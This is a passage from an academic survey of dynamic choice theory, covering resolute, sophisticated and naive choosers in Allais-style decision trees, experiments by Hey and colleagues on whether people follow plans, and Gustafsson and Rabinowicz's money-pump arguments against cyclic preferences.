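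The naive and sophisticated agents both fail the second requirement, since neither gets the free million it would have picked at 8:55. Hammond thinks they should change their attitude to risk. Machina and McClennen instead reject the first requirement, though for different reasons.

### Borne risks and adopted plans

On Machina's view, the agent should still take a risk into account after it is over. By 9:05 the agent has already had an 89% chance of getting $1M from an orange ball. Machina says that this risk is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but the agent still includes the orange balls when it compares its options at 9:05. Taking the million is then worth 1 again and gambling is worth 0.9901, so the agent prefers the million and takes it.

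McClennen's agent takes the million because it planned to, although its local preference is still for the gamble.

Lotito calls the two views "substantially equivalent", and they prescribe the same moves in this tree. Both violate separability, because either agent would gamble if it faced the same two options as a new problem. But their prescriptions differ if we change what the agent remembers at 9:05.

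Suppose the agent remembers the urn and what an orange ball would have paid, but never made a plan. Machina's agent takes the million, because its preference depends only on the history of risks, while McClennen's agent gambles because it has no plan to follow. Now suppose the agent has forgotten what an orange ball would have paid but remembers planning to take the million after a white one. McClennen's agent takes the million, but Machina's agent can't tell what it prefers. If an orange ball would have paid nothing, gambling is worth 0.02 and taking the million is worth 0.0121, so it should gamble.

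Only McClennen's agent is resolute by the definition used so far, since Machina's agent does what it prefers at the time. Machina's solution also works only where the agent has borne a risk. It doesn't apply to the potential addict or the tempted agent, because their decision trees have no chance nodes.

Raiffa asked whether someone who had drawn a white ball would let the prize for an orange one affect the choice. It seems odd to say yes, since two people with the same tastes and options would then have to choose differently at 9:05 because of a prize that neither can now win. McClennen's view has this consequence too, since the two people would have made different plans. Machina's view also raises the question of how far back the agent should count past risks. Everyone has been running risks since birth, and an agent that included all of them could hardly work out what it prefers. McClennen's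 agent can start from when it made its plan.

### McClennen's argument from better results

To show that resoluteness gets better results, McClennen gives an example, which Lotito works through, using prospects devised by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The agent has a 34% chance of reaching a node where it can take $2,400 or a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34. At the start, it prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, so it would like to gamble, but at the node it prefers the certain $2,400. At the start, it can instead choose a prospect that pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise. It ranks this below the plan to gamble but above the plan to take the $2,400. The sophisticated agent chooses this middle option because it expects to take the $2,400 if it reaches the node, while the resolute agent sticks to the plan to gamble and so gets the prospect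 it ranks highest.

Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld defend the sophisticated agent. According to Thoma, Seidenfeld replies that the agent isn't irrational for missing the better course of action, because that course was never available. If the agent is going to take the $2,400 at the node, it can't choose from the start to gamble there, just as the addict couldn't choose to stop if he were physically unable to.

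This reply is a good defense of an agent that is certain to follow its local preference. But nothing in the tree prevents the agent from gambling at the node. Verbeek points out in *Justifying Rational Choice* that the plan seems unavailable only because the agent is committed to separability, and that it becomes available again if the agent drops that commitment. Seidenfeld's reply therefore explains why a sophisticated agent isn't to blame for its result, but doesn't show that an agent ought to be sophisticated.

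The urn example supports McClennen more strongly than the Kahneman and Tversky example does. With the urn, the agent that pays the fee does worse than the resolute agent whichever ball it draws. In the Kahneman and Tversky example, the middle option is worse only by the agent's initial ranking, and it will sometimes pay more than the gamble.

McClennen has to mean "better results" by the resolute agent's own ranking at 8:55, not more money on average. Agents that gamble after a white ball win $5M ten times out of eleven, so most of them end up richer than the resolute agent. Someone who accepts separability will ask why the 8:55 ranking should count at 9:05.

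### Is success enough?

Verbeek denies that a way of choosing must succeed to be rational, or that success is enough to make it rational. He argues this for choices that don't involve chance, where a good result can't be just good luck, so we have to check how far his arguments apply to the urn.

He compares action with belief. A good method of forming beliefs aims at truth but sometimes leads to false beliefs, and a bad method sometimes leads to true ones. Similarly, a rational way of choosing aims at success but doesn't guarantee it. If so, showing that resolute agents do better doesn't prove that resoluteness is rational. David Velleman goes further and argues that picking a way of choosing by its results begs the question, because it already assumes a view about how to choose. Verbeek hesitates to endorse this, since a pragmatist like McClennen would deny that anything besides success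 needs to be shown.

Verbeek does accept that nobody should act in a way they realise will fail. This applies to the sophisticated agent, which knows when it pays the fee that taking the million later instead would leave it better off in every case. Its defence is that it also knows it won't take the million later, which brings us back to Seidenfeld's reply.

Verbeek also objects that an agent whose preferences shift may have no best outcome for resoluteness to achieve. This objection is weaker for the urn, because the agent ranks the whole prospects the same way at 9:05 as it did at 8:55, and so at least has a stable favorite among them.

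Verbeek thinks the right way to choose depends on the details of the case. He thinks a potential addict is right to be sophisticated, because his willpower may fail, and that a boy who thinks girls are awful but expects to change his mind should just let it happen. His example in favour of resoluteness is an agent that wants to minimise its largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what a lottery pays and the most that any of the lotteries the agent is considering would have paid in the same event. The agent can take lottery B immediately or wait and then choose between A and C.

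| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret among all three | Largest regret between A and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

The agent plans to wait and take A, but once B is gone, C has a lower maximum regret than A. Verbeek argues that the agent should still take A. Regret is about what one could have had, so an agent that cares about regret should include B, the option it gave up, when calculating it.

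A similar argument might apply to the urn, where 89 of the 100 balls are orange. Under risk-weighted utility, too, how much a prize counts depends on where it ranks among everything that might have happened. If the agent cares about that ranking, it has a reason to count the orange balls at 9:05. This supports Machina's account better than McClennen's, because the reason comes from how the agent values risk and would exist even if the agent had made no plan.

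### Rabinowicz's wise choice

In 1995 Włodek Rabinowicz proposed a middle position that he called wise choice. A wise agent looks ahead as a sophisticated one does, but it allows that adopting a plan may change what it later prefers. At 8:55 it asks whether it will still want to take the million at 9:05 if it now plans to. If so, it takes the million without paying the fee, and otherwise it pays the fee.

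As Verbeek notes, this means giving up two of McClennen's conditions. The wise agent violates separability when its plan affects its later preference. Otherwise, it values a plan it can fix in one move differently from the same plan carried out in steps. In return, it never relies on a plan it won't carry out. On Rabinowicz's proposal, it is partly a factual matter whether the agent can get the free million, since that depends on how far its preferences adjust to its plans. An agent whose preferences do adjust isn't choosing resolutely at 9:05, because by then it prefers the million.

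### Which preferences define the agent's ends

Thoma asks which of an agent's preferences define its ends in these trees. The agent has preferences among the prospects open to it at each moment, among the whole prospects it faced at the start, and among outcomes such as $1M and $5M. The answer matters because an agent is instrumentally rational if it takes the best means to its ends.

If the agent's ends are given by its preferences among the prospects now open, it should gamble at 9:05. Gambling fails to serve the ends it had at 8:55, but it no longer has those ends. If its ends are given by its preferences among the prospects it faced at the start, it should take the million, and there is nothing wrong with ignoring its preferences among the prospects now open. Hammond needs both of his requirements, but *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that the two are plausible only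 on different views of the agent's ends. If both kinds of preference count, the agent has conflicting ends and should compromise between them, but it need not change its preferences.

Thoma thinks the sure loss is a better argument against Allais's preferences. The sophisticated agent pays a fee and ends up with less money in every case, which looks irrational. But even this is hard to condemn if attitudes to risk are ends in their own right. Someone might value certainty so much that they would choose a guaranteed prize over a gamble that was sure to pay more, only because they wouldn't know how much more. To rule this out, we have to say that only preferences among outcomes define the agent's ends.

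But then the agent's preference for the gamble at 9:05 isn't one of its ends either, so it gives up no end by taking the million as planned. It can avoid the sure loss by being resolute, without becoming an expected utility maximiser. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma adds that separability can be justified to agents that want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations. But instrumental rationality can't require agents to want this, since it doesn't govern what they want.

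This is a strong defence of the resolute agent against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that everyone should be resolute. An agent that pays no fee and gambles at 9:05 suffers no sure loss. If only outcomes matter, it may have done nothing wrong by breaking its plan.

### Briggs and Buchak

Buchak's theory is meant to say how an ideally rational agent would choose, and not to describe how people do choose, as Briggs (2015) explains in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's book. That makes it a problem for the theory if its followers choose badly in sequence. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that they can adopt a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse in every possible case than some available alternative. (The sure-thing principle is Savage's version of the independence axiom.)

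Briggs's slides *Risk* give an example in which an agent loses a bonus by changing its mind. The example uses the same function r(p) = p², with utilities of 0, 1,000 and 2,000. The agent can choose the risky lottery at the start and get a bonus of 1 in every case, or start with the safe option and keep the chance to switch later. The safe option is worth 1,000 and the risky lottery with its bonus about 991, so a naive agent starts with the safe option. If it then learns that it holds one of the eleven tickets for which the two options differ, it switches to the risky lottery. It gets no bonus, so it does worse in every case than if it had chosen the risky lottery at the start.

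A sophisticated agent foresees the switch and takes the bonus, though it will still pay to avoid information in the urn case. A resolute agent keeps the safe option, worth 1,000, and makes neither mistake. More generally, an agent that starts on its highest-ranked plan and completes it can't follow a dominated strategy, because risk-weighted utility never ranks a plan above one that pays more in every case. Briggs's objection is serious for agents that combine Buchak's attitude to risk with separability, but it doesn't apply to those that give up separability.

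Buchak replies that Briggs's arguments reveal some drawbacks of her theory but do not show that it is mistaken. As Buchak summarises it, Briggs's complaint is that agents who follow the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. An expected utility maximiser can ignore every ticket on which its options pay the same. If Buchak's agent ignored tickets 1–89 in Allais's first choice, it would value the gamble at 1.65 and take it. With those tickets included, it values the gamble at 0.9901 and refuses it.

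A resolute agent still has to consider tickets 1–89 when it makes its plan, as does any algorithm that computes resolute plans. The agent can forget these tickets once it has made the plan. In ordinary life, where nobody lists the possibilities, an agent could easily overlook some, choose the wrong plan as a result, and then carry it out.

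## Do people carry out their plans? Laboratory experiments

Whether anyone can follow a plan against a local preference is partly an empirical question. Economists have tested it by having people choose between gambles for modest sums of money. In these experiments, as in the Allais gamble, the conflict between plan and preference comes from attitudes to risk rather than temptation.

### Why the types are hard to tell apart

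Only subjects who violate expected utility theory can show an experimenter whether people carry out their plans. Subjects who maximise expected utility rank their later options the same way before and after a chance event, so they make the same choices whether they are naive, sophisticated or resolute.

Most of these experiments rely on the common ratio effect. Many people prefer a certain £30 to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. The chances in the second choice are those in the first divided by four, so these preferences violate the independence axiom.

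Suppose a woman with these preferences has a 25% chance of reaching a node where she can take £30 or gamble on an 80% chance of £50. At the start she prefers the plan to gamble, but at the node she prefers the £30. She would take it whether she was naive or sophisticated. To separate these two types, *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) adds an option at the start that pays £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. As in McClennen's example with Kahneman and Tversky's prospects, she ranks this option below the plan to gamble and accepts it only if she is sophisticated. If she is naive or resolute, she turns it down, and if she then reaches the node, she takes the £30 if naive and gambles if resolute.

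Hey and Lotito point out two problems with the simpler method of asking a subject what she plans to do and then watching what she does. The question may give her the idea of planning, and she has no incentive to answer honestly unless the answer binds her, in which case she has precommitted.

People also choose inconsistently by accident. When experimenters ask the same question twice, subjects give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time, so one pass through a decision tree is weak evidence of what type of chooser someone is.

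### Where people switch

Between the two choices that make up the common ratio effect, there are two intermediate problems. With Hey and Lotito's amounts, they look like this:

| Problem | What the subject chooses between |
| --- | --- |
| Single draw | a 25% chance of £30, or a 20% chance of £50 |
| Fixed in advance | what to get if a 25% chance event occurs: £30, or an 80% chance of £50 |
| Chosen on arrival | the same two options, after the event has occurred |
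| No prior risk | £30, or an 80% chance of £50 |

Someone who shows the effect gambles in the single draw and takes the £30 when there is no prior risk, so she must switch somewhere between these two problems. A resolute chooser gambles in the first three problems and takes the £30 only in the last, which violates separability. A naive or sophisticated chooser gambles when she fixes her choice in advance but takes the £30 when she chooses on arrival.

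Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money. They found that people violate timing independence, the principle that someone should make the same choice whether they commit to it before the chance event or choose afterwards. A population of resolute choosers would satisfy this principle. However, they gave different decision trees to different groups, so they could compare the groups but couldn't tell which individuals were resolute.

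In *When Allais meets Ulysses* (2014), Nebout and Dubois gave all the problems to the same people. More than a quarter of their subjects satisfied the independence axiom but violated two of the dynamic principles. The table shows how this can happen. Each problem has only two options, so someone who switches twice returns to her original choice. An experimenter who looked only at the first and last problems would take her for an expected utility maximiser, although she doesn't choose like one in the problems between them.

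### Choices and bids

Hey and Lotito tried to classify individuals. They gave 50 students at the University of York three sets of four decision trees, with prizes of up to £150. The students worked in groups of five and had 15 minutes per set to practise and to bid for the right to play each tree. They then played all twelve trees. Finally, one student in each group drew a tree at random. The highest bidder for that tree paid the second-highest bid and received whatever she had won in it. Everyone also got £20 for taking part.

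A subject's bid depends on what she expects to do later. With the preferences described above, a naive subject expects to gamble at the later node, so she bids as much for the tree as a resolute subject does. A sophisticated subject bids only what the extra option is worth to her. Experimenters can therefore identify sophisticated subjects by their bids, and then tell naive subjects from resolute ones by their choices at the node.

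Hey and Lotito assumed that each subject had rank-dependent preferences, which have the same mathematical form as Buchak's risk-weighted utility. They fitted the naive, sophisticated and resolute versions to each subject's 24 bids and choices, allowing for random error, and picked the version that made the data most probable. This method classified 25 subjects as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. Among the 28 who clearly violated expected utility theory, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated.

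Some of these classifications are uncertain. For one subject, the estimated probabilities were 63% naive, 31% sophisticated and 6% resolute. The incentives were also weak. A choice affected a subject's earnings only if the group drew that tree and she had made the highest bid for it, and the chance of both was 1 in 60 for an average subject.

The number of resolute subjects surprised Hey and Lotito, who had expected resoluteness to be difficult. They suggest that the subjects used their 15 minutes to work out a strategy and saw that sticking to it was better.

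### A worked example: dividing €40

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, replaced the decision trees with a simpler task and added the myopic type. A subject divides €40 between Left and Right, knowing the chance of each. A computer then picks a side at random, and she loses the money on the other side. She divides what remains between a second Left and Right, the computer picks again, and she keeps the money on the side it picks.

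In one problem, the chance of Left is 60% at the first stage. At the second stage, it is 70% after Left and 60% after Right. Hey and Panaccione calculated what each type of person would do in this problem if they were moderately risk-averse, overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones.

| Type | Amount on Left at the first stage | Then on Left, if Left comes up | Then on Right, if Left comes up | Share on the second Left |
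| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | €20.00 | €11.04 | €8.96 | 55% |
| Naive | €27.25 | €15.05 | €12.20 | 55% |
| Sophisticated | €21.10 | €11.65 | €9.45 | 55% |
| Resolute | €27.25 | €20.88 | €6.37 | 77% |

For this person, the best amount to put on an outcome is proportional to the square of the weight she gives it. At the start, she gives "Left then Left", which has a 42% chance, a weight of about 0.38, and "Left then Right" about 0.21. Squaring these gives a split of 77 to 23. Once Left has come up, a second Left has a 70% chance, but she gives it a weight of only 0.53, against 0.47 for Right, and the best split becomes 55 to 45. The resolute subject keeps the first split, and the other three types use the second.

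An expected utility maximiser with the same attitude to money would weight each outcome by its actual probability. She would put 84% on the second Left whether she decided at the start or after the first Left, so one could not infer her type from this choice.

The myopic, naive and sophisticated types each choose a different first-stage amount, but the resolute type chooses the same amount as the naive. Those two behave differently only after Left comes up. If Right comes up, which has a 40% chance in this problem, both put half of the remaining €12.75 on each side, so the experimenters can't tell them apart.

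Hey and Panaccione therefore had 71 subjects in Rome each answer 27 such problems with different probabilities, and paid each subject for one problem chosen at random. They again fitted rank-dependent preferences to each subject by maximum likelihood, once for each type. The resolute type fitted best for 39 subjects (55%), the sophisticated for 16 (23%), the naive for 9 (13%) and the myopic for 7 (10%). The journal version, *Dynamic decision making. What do people do?* (2011), also reports a resolute majority.

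For about half of the subjects, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Among the other 36 subjects, 22 were resolute, 6 sophisticated, 6 myopic and 2 naive. The resolute share was also higher among subjects whose choices clearly violated expected utility theory, at 24 out of 35. This is encouraging because the distinction between types matters only for these people.

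Hey and Panaccione also ran their method on simulated subjects whose type they knew. The method identified every resolute and naive subject correctly, but classed 12% of myopic subjects as resolute. This is a good check on the statistics, but every simulated subject belonged to one of the four types and had the assumed kind of preferences, which may not be true of real subjects.

### Disagreement between the studies

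Half of the subjects in Hey and Lotito's study were naive, compared with 13% in Hey and Panaccione's. The studies used different tasks and different assumptions about error, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from differences between the subjects.

Georgalos's *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2021) disagrees more sharply. It studies ambiguity, where people don't know the probabilities, by having subjects make portfolio decisions before and after some of the uncertainty resolves. An ambiguity-averse agent can face the same kind of conflict as one with Allais's preferences. Among subjects who were not neutral towards ambiguity, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute.

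Ambiguity may not explain the difference, because Caferra, Hey and colleagues also used it in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* and got a different result. They repeated the money-dividing task at the University of Bari, but hid the probabilities by showing subjects a box of squares that kept changing between two colours. The proportion of each colour stayed fixed and matched the chance of Left or Right. One group of 58 students could win up to €20, and another 58 made the same choices for hypothetical money. In the paid group, expected utility best described 33 subjects, while 21 were resolute, 3 myopic and 1 sophisticated. In the unpaid group, expected utility best described 39, while 14 were resolute, 5 myopic and none sophisticated.

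The study classified almost no subjects as sophisticated, but this is weak evidence that such people are rare. The sophisticated model and expected utility fitted almost equally well for most people, and the scoring rule penalises the sophisticated model for its two extra parameters. The study also had no separate naive type, so any naive planners were classified as another type.

The results for the resolute model also look unreliable. Expected utility is the special case of the model in which a subject perceives no ambiguity, and the estimates for every subject are close to that case. The resolute model should therefore fit about as well as expected utility, but it often fits far better or far worse, which suggests that something went wrong in the estimation. Until someone explains this, the study is weak evidence that people are resolute under ambiguity.

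The three studies that find many resolute subjects share an author, John Hey, and a method. They fit a model of each type to each person's choices and assign the person to the type that fits best. The proportion of people who are resolute is therefore much less certain than any one of these studies suggests.

### What a "resolute" subject has done

In Hey and Panaccione's experiment, subjects had to wait at least 45 seconds before confirming the first division and 15 seconds before confirming the second. The session lasted about 90 minutes. A subject who followed a plan had to remember it for about a minute, and the screen showed the probabilities for the second stage again.

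The resolute subject also had little temptation to resist. In the worked example, she divides €27.25 as planned, although by then she would prefer a different division. At that point, she values the planned division as much as a certain €12.96 and the one she would prefer as much as a certain €13.66. Following the plan costs her 70 cents, and since she had a 1 in 27 chance of being paid for that problem, the expected cost is under 3 cents. Someone who can follow a plan in this experiment may still be unable to resist a stronger temptation, such as a cigarette.

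It is also unclear whether these subjects had a contrary preference. A subject might work out all her amounts at the start and enter the rest when the computer asks for them, without reconsidering. The experimenters would classify her as resolute, but this is closer to inertia than to resolve. They did rule out the simplest kind of inertia, leaving the slider where it was, because the computer set it to a random position before each division.

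Emotion could have a similar effect. *Are bygones bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2005) mentions the psychology of feelings and risk-taking as one reason to doubt separability. A subject who has just seen Left come up might feel lucky and put more on the more likely side than she otherwise would. In the worked example, that would move her from the naive division towards the resolute one even if she had no plan.

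Even a subject who thinks carefully at the second stage might be following Machina rather than McClennen. If she still takes into account the outcomes that the first draw ruled out, she prefers the 77% division at the time she makes it. Hey and Panaccione use "resolute" for both views, and their data can't distinguish between the two.

A direct test would give each subject a new problem with no first stage, in which she divides €27.25 at the same odds. If she put 55% on Left there, but 77% when the same choice came second, the experimenters would observe a violation of separability directly instead of inferring it from a fitted model. To show that the plan was responsible, they would also have to vary whether she had made one, without asking her.

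## A money pump for cyclic preferences, and six ways of being resolute

In every case so far, the resolute agent had a favourite outcome or prospect when it made its plan. An agent with cyclic preferences has no favourite, because it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever one it plans to get, it would prefer another. These preferences are strict and never change, so the conflict doesn't come from a craving or from the way the agent weighs risk.

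In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone choosing how much sugar to have in her coffee. Cup A has one lump, B has two and C has three. She can't taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C to A because she has a sweet tooth.

Rabinowicz (2000) points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that cycles can also arise when someone compares pairs of options in several respects. Suppose a tenant ranks three flats in the order A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on light; and C, A, B on quiet. If the tenant prefers whichever flat in a pair ranks higher in most respects, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Rabinowicz extends the pattern to 100 options and 100 respects, where each option loses to the next in 99 of them.

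### A pump that foresight can't stop

A money pump is a series of offers, known in advance, that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In the standard version, the agent starts with A. An exploiter offers it C for A, then B for C, and then A for B plus a small fee. Call this outcome A−. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, some fee should be small enough that it also prefers A− to B. A myopic agent accepts all three offers and ends up with what it started with, minus the fee.

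A sophisticated agent avoids the pump by predicting that it would accept the last offer. Taking B would therefore leave it with A−, and it prefers C to A−, so it would refuse B. This makes the first offer a choice between C and A, and the agent takes C and stops, having paid nothing. McClennen accepted that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences in this way, and so did Rabinowicz until 1997.

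Rabinowicz then found a pump that works on sophisticated agents. If the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage, for up to three stages in total. The agent predicts that it will accept whatever he offers at the last stage, since nothing follows. Refusing an earlier offer leaves it one step behind in the cycle. If it accepts every time, it goes from A to C to B to A−. If it refuses once and then accepts twice, it ends up with B, which it likes less than A−. It therefore accepts every time and pays the fee.

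This argument has a weakness. The agent has to predict what it would do after refusing an offer it ought to have accepted. If it had just made one irrational choice, it might reasonably expect to make another. If it expects certain further irrational choices, it should refuse the first offer, and the pump no longer works.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this weakness with a shorter series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance. This time, accepting any offer ends the series.

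| Node | Offer | If the agent refuses | What it is really choosing between | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A−, in exchange for A | it goes on to node 2 | A− and B | pays the fee |
| 2 | B, in exchange for A | it goes on to node 3 | B and C | takes B |
| 3 | C, in exchange for A | it keeps A for free | C and A | takes C |

Backward induction starts at node 3, where the agent prefers C to A and would take C. At node 2, refusing B would lead to C, and the agent prefers B to C, so it would take B. At node 1, refusing to pay would lead to B, and the agent prefers A− to B, so it pays immediately, although it could have kept A by refusing three times.

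This argument assumes only that the agent remains rational, and trusts itself to remain so, as long as it has made no irrational choice. Suppose it would be rational to refuse to pay at node 1. The agent would then reach node 2 still rational and trusting itself. If refusing B there were also rational, it would expect to take C at node 3. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B isn't rational and it would take B. Refusing to pay would therefore lead to B, which it likes less than A−, so that refusal wasn't rational either. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use a money pump against people who dislike unknown probabilities, and they too avoid assuming that someone expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

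The fee can be as large as the exploiter likes if the agent's preferences between neighbouring options still hold when the preferred option costs one cent more. The last offer is C for one cent, the offer before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for just over $1,000,000, which the agent accepts.

As in the Allais case, someone could defend the agent by saying that it can't make its later self refuse C, so it can't secure A at node 1. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given the agent's preferences. But he is criticising those preferences, which are why the agent can't rely on itself to keep A.

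### What a resolute agent has to refuse

A resolute agent can keep A by planning to refuse every offer. At node 1, it doesn't pay because it expects to keep A for free. At node 2, it refuses B because it prefers A. Neither choice goes against its preferences. But at node 3, the exploiter offers it C for free, and it has to refuse even though it prefers C to A.

Every plan that avoids the fee requires a refusal like this at some node.

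| Plan | Outcome | Offer the agent must refuse, though it prefers it to this outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse everything | A | C, at node 3 |
| Refuse twice, then take C | C | B, at node 2 |
| Refuse once, then take B | B | A−, at node 1 |
| Pay immediately | A− | none |

If the agent took C at node 3, the series would end and it would have C without having paid a fee. It loses money because it expects to take C there. That expectation would lead it to take B at node 2, and expecting to take B leads it to pay at node 1.

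This makes the plan harder to defend than the plans in the earlier cases. On day 0, the tempted agent wanted its later self to wait, but the agent in the pump prefers C to A even while it is planning to refuse C.

A resolute agent also needs some way to choose a plan. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can judge at least one option worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if it can't. With a vicious cycle, the agent has no plan to adopt. McClennen assumed there is always an acceptable option. Gustafsson describes a rule that would provide one. The rule excludes an option if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. This excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option A− beats, but it allows A, B and C. The agent can then plan to keep A, although the rule gives it no reason to pick A over B or C.

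### Choosing against a preference

Gustafsson distinguishes six things "being resolute" might mean at node 3. On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent refuses C while still preferring it. This approach is closest to the definition used so far.

Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against what one prefers, all things considered, at the moment of choice. The descriptions of A and C already include everything the agent cares about, so nothing else could count in favour of A.

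David Gauthier, another defender of sticking to plans, suggests that the agent can compare following its plan with never having made one. Without the plan, it would have ended up with A−, so keeping A is an improvement. Gustafsson replies that this comparison no longer applies by node 3, because abandoning the plan there gets the agent C, not A−.

The agent has a better reply on Rabinowicz's account of preference, where preferring C to A means judging C the right choice when those are the only two options. An agent with that preference can consistently judge A an acceptable choice from all four outcomes. A resolute agent could then regard refusing C as the last step in carrying out a choice it made at node 1, when all four were available. It could add that C is worse than B, which it has just turned down, whereas A is better than both of the options it has turned down.

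To reason like this, the agent has to remember its plan or the earlier offers and treat them as relevant to its choice. Someone who accepts separability will say that B and A− are gone and only C and A remain. The Counter-Preferential Approach is therefore coherent for an agent that rejects separability, but it can't persuade anyone who accepts separability. Thoma defends resoluteness in the Allais gamble on the grounds that only preferences among outcomes define an agent's ends. The agent can't use that defence here, because C and A are themselves outcomes.

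### Losing the ability to deviate

On the Constraint Approach, an agent that has adopted a plan cannot depart from it. It keeps A because it cannot take C at node 3.

Gustafsson finds this implausible as an account of what agents can do, because people who have made a plan can usually still break it, even if they won't. He also argues that an agent with this power faces a different problem from the original one. If the agent can use node 1 to remove its later options, the decision tree should show this as an extra move, just as Odysseus can either have himself tied to the mast or sail past untied. The exploiter can then make this move costly. If it costs more than the fee, the agent prefers to pay the fee. If it costs less, the agent binds itself and has still paid for A, which it could have kept for free.

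A defender could reply that some people can bind themselves at no cost, just by deciding. They would keep their money, but they would be using precommitment, so their success wouldn't show that it is rational to refuse C when one could take it.

### Coming to prefer the plan

McClennen's agent, as Rabinowicz describes it, judges its options differently once it has committed to a plan. Gustafsson calls this the Revision Approach. When the agent adopts the plan to refuse everything, it starts to prefer A to C, so it refuses C at node 3 without any conflict.

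Gustafsson makes the same complaint about an extra move. If planning changes the agent's preferences, then refusing the first offer with a plan is a different option from refusing it without one, and the exploiter can attach a cost to it. Rabinowicz had already considered and rejected this kind of complaint, writing that "a resolute agent is not a robot". He argues that the agent meets each offer as a new opportunity and could still accept, so it carries out its plan through a series of decisions in the original tree. His reply seems right for an agent that chooses at each node to keep its plan. It less clearly covers the change of preference, which happens when the agent adopts the plan and needn't involve any later decision.

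Gustafsson has a second objection, which is harder to answer. If an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to avoid paying, the money-pump argument has succeeded, because it was meant to show that something is wrong with those preferences. He therefore isn't worried by evidence that people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely. Perhaps they see what is happening, recognize the problem with their preferences, and revise them.

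The agent might reply that it revises its preferences only while the plan lasts. The coffee drinker can prefer three lumps to one on every ordinary morning and suspend this preference on the rare day when someone tries to exploit it. Gustafsson would answer that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational to have that combination in any situation. He uses this principle throughout the book. One could reject it and say that preferences which cause trouble only in contrived cases are good enough for ordinary life. But that defence of cyclic preferences relies on money pumps being rare rather than on the agent being resolute.

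### Caring about the plan itself

On two other readings, the agent has a reason to stick to its plan, but its ranking of the cups of coffee doesn't change. On the Second-Order Approach, it still prefers C to A, but it also has a preference about its preferences, which is to stand by its plans and not act on a wish to abandon them.

Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences, which should include everything it cares about. If the agent cares enough about steadfastness to refuse C, then overall it prefers refusing C. Wanting something and wanting not to act on that want are different states, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wants not to smoke it. But appealing to this difference doesn't help much against the money pump, because a decision theorist still needs to know which want prevails when the exploiter offers C.

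If the agent also cares about steadfastness, it is following what Gustafsson calls the Fine-Grained Approach. The outcomes at node 3 become "A, having kept the plan" and "C, having broken it", and the agent prefers the first.

Gustafsson thinks there must be limits on describing outcomes in such detail. Otherwise any series of choices would count as consistent, since one could always describe the outcomes so that the agent preferred what it got. He would treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He then argues that it is irrational to care about keeping the plan for its own sake. Whatever reasons the agent had for adopting the plan no longer apply at node 3, and the agent preferred C to A even when it adopted the plan.

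He adds that caring about not being pumped wouldn't help the agent. Once it has refused to pay at node 1, nobody can pump it, so this concern gives it no reason to refuse C at node 3. It would therefore still take C at node 3 and B at node 2. To refuse the fee at node 1, it would have to prefer B to A− just because paying would count as being pumped. But it already knows it won't keep A, so it should treat the loss of A as a sunk cost.

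Gustafsson admits that his limits go beyond a purely formal theory, which would let an agent prefer anything. He also has to say when the past may matter to an agent's preferences. In an example from Machina, a mother with one treat and two children flips a coin, and then wants to give the treat to the child who won. Gustafsson accepts her preference because a fair distribution is a different outcome from an unfair one, and the past coin toss is part of what makes it fair. A defender of the Fine-Grained Approach can ask why the past may not also matter to someone who values keeping her word to herself. Many people do value this, and it is hard to see what is irrational about it. But then refusing C is what such an agent most prefers, so she isn't choosing resolutely.

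Under the sixth reading, the Conservative Approach, an agent should follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help at node 3, where the agent does prefer not to, but it matters when preferences are incomplete.

### Desirable but not required

Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute agent with a benign cycle avoids exploitation, and he regards resoluteness as a useful ability that people have to different degrees and can improve with practice. But he denies that rationality requires it. On his view, whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when it makes the decision. If it can't control its later choices, it has to take that into account now, like any other fact.

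Rabinowicz compares the agent to a married couple with shared assets. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. An exploiter can charge the wife a fee to trade A for B, then the husband a fee to trade B for C, then the wife another fee to trade C for A. The couple loses money although neither of them has cyclic preferences or makes an irrational choice. He thinks that if this doesn't show that either spouse is irrational, similar losses needn't show that a single person is.

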